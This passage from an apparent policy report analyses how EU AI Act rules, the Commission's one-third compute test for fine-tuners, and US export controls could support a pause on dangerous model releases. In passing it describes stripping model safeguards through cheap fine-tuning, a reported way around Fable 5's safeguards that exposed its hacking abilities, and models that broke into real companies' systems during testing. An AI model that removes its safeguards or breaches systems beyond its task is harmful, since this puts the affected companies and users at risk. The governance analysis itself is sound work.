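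An order in October would have worked much better. The company should have notified the Commission during training, so the AI Office would have known that a systemic-risk model was coming. Whether it also knew about the danger would have depended on the company's own tests and on whether officials asked for the results. To make the Act useful in a pause, the AI Office would need to ask for test results and publication plans as soon as it received a notification.

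### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers involves OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed. After the break-ins of summer 2026, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited by Constantin. Constantin also quotes Virkkunen as saying that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

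Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The main legal dispute is whether the Act's research exclusion covers the two incidents, since both happened during testing. Some lawyers argue that it does. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view because it covers risks from a model's development. The Commission could also argue that the tests took place in real-world conditions because the models broke into real companies' systems, although neither laboratory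 intended that.

If its view prevails, the Commission would have a stronger basis for acting on a dangerous internal test result before a company publishes the weights. If the lawyers are right, it might have to wait until the model reaches the market.

The inquiries also show roughly how fast the Commission moves. OpenAI disclosed its break-in in July, and by early December, more than four months after the enforcement powers took effect, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. It did not treat the matter as an emergency, so it might move faster during a pause. But at this pace, and given AISI's estimate of the lag, a comparable open-weight model could be available for download before the Commission decided whether to investigate.

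## When European guidance treats a fine-tuner as a provider, 2025 to 2026

The European Commission can act directly against a fine-tuner only if the fine-tuner counts as a provider. One recital of the EU AI Act covers the fine-tuning of general-purpose models into new ones, but no article sets a test for when a fine-tuner becomes a provider. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

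### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a fine-tuner (a "downstream modifier" in the Commission's terms) becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The rule applies only to fine-tuners other than the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that a model fine-tuned by its original developer is still the same model, and the developer's existing duties continue.

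The Commission chose a proportion because the same fine-tuning data takes more computation on a larger model. A fixed line, like the one in SB 1047, would cover some people only because they had picked a large model to modify. If the fine-tuner trains all the parameters, the model's size cancels out:

fine-tuning FLOP ÷ original FLOP ≈ (6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

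A fine-tuner therefore crosses the line by training on about a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, but the developer may not have disclosed the number of training tokens. A fine-tuner who cannot find or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fallback threshold. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose above 10^23. The fallback can be much lower than a third of the model's actual training compute, so a developer that keeps its training figures secret may leave its fine-tuners with more legal duties.

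### The arithmetic for a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose a company publishes a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold above which a fine-tuner counts as a provider is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company had kept the number of tokens secret and nobody could estimate it, a fallback threshold about 63 times lower would have applied.

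A fine-tuner who trains the model on 1 billion tokens uses about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 5,000 times below the line. The guidelines also let people estimate computation from their hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × average share of the peak achieved

In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second but achieves half of that in practice. At that rate, eight chips would finish the 1-billion-token job in about 30 hours. Reaching the threshold would take 1,000 chips about seven weeks.

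Reinforcement learning can use far more computation. The model attempts many problems, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If the model makes 100 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, adjusting the weights on those 1 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

Generating the attempts takes another 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. For systemic-risk models, the guidelines count the computation used to generate private training data, including discarded data. For other models, they count only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", which probably excludes the attempts. They also exclude the training of separate reward models, which some developers use as graders.

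| Fine-tuning run on the 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 examples | 200,000 | 8.4 × 10^16 | 1 part in 25 million |
| Specialist data | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 1 part in 5,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, weight updates only | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^23 | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning, including the attempts | 1 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 27% |
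| A run that reaches the line | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 100% |

For a run four times as large, counting the attempts would raise the total from 1.7 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take it over the threshold.

### Building up a model in steps

The rule could also miss a large change made in stages. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not specify whether one fine-tuner's successive modifications add up, and advises companies to keep a running total. It is even less clear what happens when different companies build on each other's work. If three companies in turn each added 10^24 FLOP to the 70-billion-parameter model, the total would be well over the threshold, but no company would have crossed it alone.

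*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, December 2025) reports that a spring 2025 draft of the guidelines also made a fine-tuner a provider if the modification took the combined computation past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. The final guidelines leave this test out. If a 100-billion-parameter model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tuning it on 2.5 trillion tokens adds 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That takes the total past the systemic-risk threshold but is only a sixth of the original computation. The original developer stayed below the threshold and the fine-tuner below the one-third line, so it is doubtful that either would have the duties of a systemic-risk provider.

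### What a fine-tuner above the line has to do

If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the fine-tuner's duties as a provider cover only the modification. The fine-tuner must document the changes, have a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. A fine-tuner based outside the EU also needs a representative there. An open-source release removes the documentation and representative duties, as it does for an original developer.

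If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too. The fine-tuner then has all the duties of a systemic-risk provider. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large modification. The Commission could also ask the fine-tuner to withdraw the model.

This applies only if the fine-tuner places the model on the EU market. A criminal group that spent 10^25 FLOP on fine-tuning and kept the model to itself would not be a provider, unless it used it to run a service for other people.

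### Whether computation is the right measure

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy paperwork. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that many European businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet the test for becoming a provider, and describe the test as "primarily forward-looking" because fine-tuning may come to use more computation.

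That is a sensible way to treat the hospital that adapts a model to its medical records, but it does little about dangerous modifications, which can take very little computation. Hacker and Holweg cite research on emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour widely and unexpectedly. The table's first row uses OpenAI's estimate, from the debate over SB 1047, of how many examples are needed to start changing a model's behaviour. Removing a model's refusals can take minutes, as AISI found, so a person could do it millions of times without using enough computation to reach the threshold.

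CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that computation may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as fine-tuning, distillation and small specialised models improve. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and letting a model do more computation when answering.

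The Commission's best reply is that computation is only an indicator. A modification that removed the safeguards from a systemic-risk model could count as a significant change in systemic risk even if it used little computation, which would make the fine-tuner a provider under the guidelines' general test. But the FAQ describes the exceptional cases as "specifically" those above one-third, and a fine-tuner would quote that in court. The Commission would have a stronger case if it had published an example of a modification that used little computation but still made the fine-tuner a provider.

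Enforcement also depends on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to verify the computation that developers report, or to check that they have disclosed every relevant training run. The Commission allows estimates to be wrong by up to 30%, so a fine-tuner who honestly reports 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in the example may have exceeded the threshold.

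### Who is responsible below the line

Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a modified model complies if the fine-tuner stays below the threshold for becoming a provider. Orrick reads this as suggesting that the original provider remains responsible. But the Act does not require fine-tuners to tell the original provider what they changed, so the provider may be unable to update its documentation or risk assessment.

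Hacker and Holweg think it makes no sense to put this duty on the original provider, which often will not know about the fine-tuning. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the much riskier chatbot that results.

The guidelines partly address this for systemic-risk models. The Commission says developers cannot foresee the effects of modifications above the one-third compute threshold, which implies that they should consider smaller ones before release. That might stop a dangerous release, but it doesn't require anyone to test the modified versions that appear afterwards. For models without systemic-risk status, nobody has to assess these risks even before release.

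Orrick suggests that providers fill the gap by contract. A licence could require fine-tuners to report their changes, allow audits and pay any resulting fines. This works reasonably well between two companies that know each other, but is much less practical for a model with thousands of anonymous downloads. Strict terms could also make the developer lose its open-source exemption, although the guidelines allow open-source licences to include proportionate safety restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to the public.

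A fine-tuner may also become a provider by marketing a model under its own name. Orrick bases this on the Commission's general guide to product law, and Hacker and Holweg reach a similar result by analogy with the Act's rules for high-risk systems. They would treat a company that offered "PromptCompany-GPT" as a provider, but not one that used an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". If courts accepted this, many people who post modified models under their own names could become providers after very little training, which would be hard to reconcile with the one-third rule. A malicious fine-tuner could avoid being treated as a provider on this basis by picking a different name.

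### Article 25 and high-risk systems

Fine-tuners can also acquire duties under Article 25, which has no computation threshold. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that operate as safety components in critical infrastructure. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

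- puts its name or trademark on the system
- substantially modifies it, and it remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

Suppose a company buys a system for ranking job applicants, built on an open-weight model, and retrains it on its own hiring records. The retraining counts as a substantial modification if the seller's original compliance assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that planned retraining does not count if the seller describes it in the technical documentation. If the retraining does count, the buyer takes over the provider's duties, and the seller must supply documentation, warnings about known failures and technical access for testing. The seller does not have to help with a change of purpose if it clearly ruled out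 high-risk uses in advance.

The third route requires no training. Hacker and Holweg argue that a personnel department becomes a provider as soon as it uses ChatGPT to screen a few candidates. But someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and posts it for hackers probably has no duties under Article 25, because general hacking tools are not among the Act's high-risk categories. Article 25 would then leave out the fine-tuners who matter most in a pause over cyber capabilities.

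Article 25 would not help immediately even where it applies. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the July amendments postponed the duties for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that the AI Office was still working on guidelines about substantial modification and the division of responsibility between companies.

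### Tests based on risk or behaviour

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third computation threshold and add a check of likely consequences, based on an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, likely and hard to detect they are. A fine-tuner who crossed the threshold or found a major new risk would become a provider. Training on hate speech would raise concern, but training on well-chosen machinery data normally would not. By the same logic, someone who trained a model on working cyberattacks could become a provider with very little computation. But fine-tuners would carry out the check themselves, and anyone with bad intentions would skip it.

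In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. Regulators could compare the two versions' capabilities, or their answers to individual questions. Comparing answers reveals changes that an overall score hides. If both versions answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, they may still differ on as many as 40, because each could fail on a different 20. An easier option is to predict the change from the fine-tuning method, data and computation, once experiments have established how well such predictions work. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold, which they consider a legal and policy decision. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to say in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model.

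*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes three triggers for disclosing or retesting a modified system: a change in capability, a drift in behaviour, or a change to a component. Abraham and Bucknall designed these triggers for hosted models, which companies can alter without telling users, and their survey leaves out open-weight releases that have no hosted service. The capability trigger would be the easiest to adapt to published weights, since anyone can download the original and modified versions and run the same tests on both.

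For a pause, however, what the modified model can do matters more than how much it was changed. Suppose the trigger is a 50% success rate on a hacking test. A fine-tuner who raises a model from 45% to 55% has made a fairly small but dangerous change, while one who trains the same model to write poetry may have changed it far more without doing any harm. A pause law could therefore apply the same capability limit to every published version, whoever made it. Ten runs on AISI's simulated networks would cost less than $500 at its estimated price for GLM-5.2. Testing every modified model on Hugging Face this way would still be impractical, so officials would have to choose the popular or suspicious ones.

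### Revisions and enforcement in 2026

The one-third rule appears not to have changed in 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) page still had the July 2025 text when it was archived in May. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the computation threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the Commission raised the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the fallback threshold for fine-tuners of systemic-risk models would also rise tenfold, to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

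No action against a fine-tuner had become public by early December. The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic concern companies that develop their own models.

During a pause, the Commission could tighten the rule without new legislation, because it can amend or withdraw the guidelines. But to cover the 1-billion-token job in the example, it would have to lower the threshold from a third of the original computation to less than 1/15,000. Many hospitals and universities that adapt a model and share the result could then become providers, while a person who removed the safeguards with a few hundred training examples would still be far below the threshold.

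## Export controls on model weights, 2025 to 2026

US export law covers software and technical information as well as goods, and weights on a public website can reach every country at once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this law to make Anthropic withdraw two closed models in one evening. The department may not be able to stop an open-weight release the same way, because its regulations exclude most software that is already public.

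The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export control system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company needs a licence if BIS's control list requires one for the item and destination, or if BIS tells the company in writing that it needs one. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

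### The January 2025 rule

The Biden administration added model weights to the export control list in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, listed them under entry 4E091, which covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Later fine-tuning counted toward that total (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, 2025).

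Sending such weights to any foreign country required a licence, and BIS would normally refuse one unless the destination was one of 18 allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in those countries could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. BIS worried that a single stolen copy could spread around the world, and that a terrorist group with the weights might have permanent access to the model's full abilities. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules, but it placed no new limits on hosted access.

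Published weights were exempt. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and judged the best ones weaker than the best closed models. It also thought that open weights helped small research groups study safety and small companies build products such as translation tools. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and, citing NTIA's report, promised to keep watching the risks. A laboratory therefore needed permission to send a very large model to a bank in Brazil, but not to publish the model's weights online.

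BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, because nobody would have reason to steal them. Each new best open-weight model would therefore have exempted more closed models. Leading open-weight models were only months behind the leading closed ones in 2026, so by then the rule would have covered only fairly recent closed models.

If a company fine-tuned published weights and kept the result private, the new version stayed exempt as long as the fine-tuning used no more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If the best published model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, the limit would be 2.25 × 10^25. A company that fine-tuned that model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26, but could still export its version without a licence. With 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it would need a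 licence unless it published the weights. This exemption protected fine-tuners from a rule aimed at closed laboratories, and would not have stopped anyone from publishing a dangerous modified model.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration began to rescind it and told officials not to enforce it, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Lawyers still describe its status differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a "non-enforcement policy". Reviving the rule would not restrict open weights. In August 2025, after OpenAI released two open-weight models, the White House official Michael Kratsios said America should offer the best open models for export, as Export Compliance Daily's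 *White House Official* (2025) reported.

### Whether publishing can need a licence

The exemption for open weights relied on an older provision of the export regulations, section 734.7, known as the published exclusion. Unclassified software and technology fall outside the regulations once they have been made available to the public without restrictions on passing them on (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Posting them on a public website is one way to do this (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). According to WilmerHale, whether an open-weight model qualifies depends on its licence terms.

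The regulations apply to a model's weights while they are unpublished on the company's private servers, but not once anyone can download them. Uploading the weights for release is both the export and the publication, so it is unclear whether BIS can require a licence for it.

The government would argue from the words "has been" that weights not yet public are still subject to the regulations, so a company that uploads them for foreigners to download is exporting a controlled item. BIS seems to have thought it had this power in January 2025, because it wrote of the benefits of letting developers publish weights "without a license" and said it was not imposing controls "today". The State Department made a similar argument about gun design files in 2013, under separate rules for arms exports.

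A publisher would argue that the regulations already protect the steps before publication. A researcher may send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign journal editors with the aim of publishing it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2024) excludes the results of fundamental research from the rules if the researcher intends to publish them.

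Older official guidance also suggests that publishing technology does not require an export licence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) put technology that "has been or will be published" in a single category. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) said that a scientist whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication needed no export licence, although publishing without clearance could bring penalties under other laws. It would be strange to exempt the preparations for publishing something and then require a licence to publish it.

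On the current text, the publisher probably has the better argument. But the guidance was written with academic papers in mind, and the 2001 edition excluded encryption software moved from the arms list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also change the regulation, which already controls some published encryption software, along with files posted online that are ready for a 3D printer to make a gun. According to the control list, BIS controls encryption software "because of its functional capacity" and not for any information it contains. That reasoning would fit weights well, and it resembles the argument that won in *Corley*, the DVD case.

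BIS could therefore add a third exception for weights above a set capability level. It could act quickly, because the 2018 act lets it issue rules without first asking for public comment. The exception could also cover weights that are already online, so that a US hosting site would need a licence to keep offering them to foreigners. It would not remove copies already abroad, and the First Amendment questions would remain.

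### The letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department acted soon after Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for the general public, and Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity model underneath it. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, writes that another US company had told senior officials about a way around the safeguards, which could give users the model's full hacking abilities.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required an individual licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. The restriction applied "until further notice" and covered Anthropic's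 own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. As it understood the problem, someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the letter contained no technical account to compare with the company's. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

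On 26 June the department dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's foreign staff could also use the model again. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious use of its models, to find and deal with security risks, and to help write standards for later releases, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

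### The legal basis

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter cited two provisions, but neither clearly supports it.

Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter required a licence for foreigners from every country, including civilians from countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

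The other provision, section 4817 of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the Commerce Department had followed that section's process of interagency review and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

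A more basic dispute is whether using a hosted model is an export. BIS had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the 2014 opinion dealt with what is now called software as a service. Someone using Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and this suggests that BIS did not already have it.

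The department's best reply may be that enough access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to a model an export.

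Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that some individual answers might be controlled technology because they contain information needed to make controlled items. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such items, so the department had a fairly weak case on hosted access.

Using sanctions law would have been at least as risky legally. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute, lets the president restrict many dealings with foreigners, and sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. However, the act bars controls on "informational materials", a limit that Congress did not put in the export statute, and a developer who wanted to post weights could argue that they qualify.

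### Speed, breadth and the courts

The letter worked the same evening, while the European Commission's ordinary route to a withdrawal would take about 50 days on an optimistic estimate. BIS was faster mostly because it did not have to test the model, publish its evidence or wait for Anthropic's reply.

The letter restricted only foreigners, but in practice Americans lost access too. It could also have slowed Anthropic's research, since foreign employees could not use the models without a licence. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading US laboratories at up to 70%. The share who would need a licence is smaller, because citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. Even so, an export letter can interfere with a laboratory's internal work, while a ban on releases would not.

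The action was narrow in that it bound only one company. The House members asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to the continued availability of comparable capabilities elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days and advertised it as free of borders. They see this as a response to the letter. That may be true of the marketing, but Z.ai must have been building the model for months.

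BIS could imitate a triggered pause by sending letters to every comparable US laboratory on the same evening. It would need some reason to think that each model posed a risk but, judging by the June letter, it might not have to give much detail. Sometimes a request might be enough. According to Mayer Brown, another developer limited the launch of its new models on 26 June to a small group of partners because the government asked it to.

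Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could take a more orderly approach in future by setting technical parameters for the models that concern it and publishing a control under 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list. Every developer would then know the threshold. This would be closer to a triggered pause than secret letters would be, since the same capability limit would apply to everyone.

Courts had little time to examine the June order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers and that the models were informational materials. A week later the department lifted the controls, which ended most of what Legion wanted the court to stop. Such challenges are hard anyway because Congress exempted export decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that BIS exceeded its legal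 authority or violated the Constitution. A company also has commercial reasons to negotiate instead of suing, especially while its best products are offline. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

### A letter to a laboratory about to post weights

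Suppose Lab A reports its dangerous finding on a Monday, Lab B plans to post comparable weights on Wednesday, and Congress has passed no pause law. On Tuesday, BIS tells Lab B in writing that the lab needs a licence before giving the weights to any foreign person.

A letter that mentioned only exports would in effect ban Lab B from publishing the model, because anyone in the world can download from a public site. Even if Lab B limited downloads to verified Americans, one of them could repost the file. Lab B could still offer the model through its own servers, unless the letter also covered hosted access, as the one to Anthropic did.

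Parts of the government's case would be stronger than in June. Lab B would be sending the weights themselves abroad, so the advisory opinions on cloud access would not help it. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. The government could also more easily show a risk that a foreign intelligence service would get the model, since the service could download a copy.

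Lab B's main defence would be the exclusion for published material. This did little for Anthropic because the public had received only Fable 5's answers, not its weights. Lab B would argue that BIS cannot require a licence to publish weights, because publication takes them outside its regulations. It would also argue that the letter is a prior restraint without a deadline or judicial review, the same defects the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption rules in *Bernstein*. Vagle's proposal to build First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights would address these defects, but the June letter contained no such protections.

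These are good arguments, but Lab B would probably not test them by publishing on Wednesday. If it lost, its managers could face criminal penalties, and it could never take the weights back. Lab B would more likely delay the release and either sue or negotiate. For a government that wants a few weeks' delay, a letter of doubtful legality might be enough. That is an uncomfortable basis for a pause, because the lab would be complying largely out of fear of penalties, and a court might later rule that the government never had the power to restrict the release.

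BIS would have to send its letters before or at the same moment as it announced the finding. If Lab B heard about the finding on Monday and posted its weights that night, a letter sent on Tuesday would be too late, because the exclusion would apply on almost any reading and people around the world would have copies. An announced pause could even encourage some developers to publish early.

### After publication

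*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), written for Lawfare in September, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". The events of June support the first claim. BIS could shut down Fable 5 only because every user depended on Anthropic's servers.

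Regulators could plausibly restrict access to unreleased models on US companies' servers, or to the chips and data centres needed to run and fine-tune large models. BIS tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in November 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that denying hardware achieves much, since Chinese laboratories came close to the frontier during three years of chip controls. But even if hardware controls can't stop a country from catching up over several years, they might stop a small group from fine-tuning a very large model during a pause of a few months.

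US export controls largely cannot restrict foreign releases. A letter to Z.ai would have little force, because Z.ai is in China and a model does not fall under US export rules just because Americans download it. Under the diffusion rule, the US claimed authority over some models trained abroad on controlled chips, but exempted those with public weights. Putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, as later proposed, would restrict exports to them but would not by itself remove their weights from the internet.

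A US citizen who downloads published weights and fine-tunes them in the United States exports nothing, so BIS has no transaction to license. Sending the new, unpublished weights to a foreign partner would be an export. Posting them online would raise the same question as Lab B's release. In principle, BIS could write to the fine-tuner before the weights were posted, but it would have to know who that person was and what the new version could do.

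## Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models, July to December 2026

Hedlin notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so a pause that bound only American and European developers would leave out the main source of new weights. The United States or the European Union could stop its own companies from using a Chinese model, or punish the developer, but would probably need the Chinese government's help to prevent a release. In the second half of 2026, after a Chinese company released the model Kimi K3, American officials argued mostly about restricting use and punishing developers.

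### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the model alarmed Silicon Valley because it came close to the performance of frontier American models at a fraction of the cost. Within days, the Trump administration was looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists regulatory pressure, procurement limits and security warnings among the alternatives to an outright ban.

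The administration's main public complaint was distillation. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign developers for stealing from American companies through distillation. Michael Kratsios of the White House then accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Bessent added that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

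It is unclear how much Kimi K3 owed to distillation. Uren quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who doubts that distillation could explain the model's performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick 2026) reports that people Masnick spoke to could not see how Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5 in the short time it had been available. Moonshot could still have copied from older models.

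This dispute is mostly irrelevant to a pause, because a company could build a dangerous model without copying anyone, or distil a harmless one. If the law restricted only distilled models, officials would first have to prove how the developer had trained its model, when the urgent question would be what the model could do.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's position

Nvidia organised an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged Washington on 24 July not to restrict open weights. The letter compares them with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, and argues that they increase competition and let customers control their own data. Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the weekend, which left Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not signed. Some signatories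 had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the companies that run the models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed instead keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against large-scale distillation and requiring pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

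Amodei also disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

Axios reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Masnick is also suspicious, noting that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and he regards distillation as a form of learning, not theft. Anthropic would benefit from having fewer cheap competitors, but its testing proposal would apply to its own models too. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* similarly calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that there is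 no reason to exempt open-weight models from requirements to reduce risk.

Mandatory testing could still keep a particular model's weights private if the law let officials block models that failed. Amodei accepts that his testing proposal also needs the Chinese government's support, because testing would have to be global to work.

### What the administration did next

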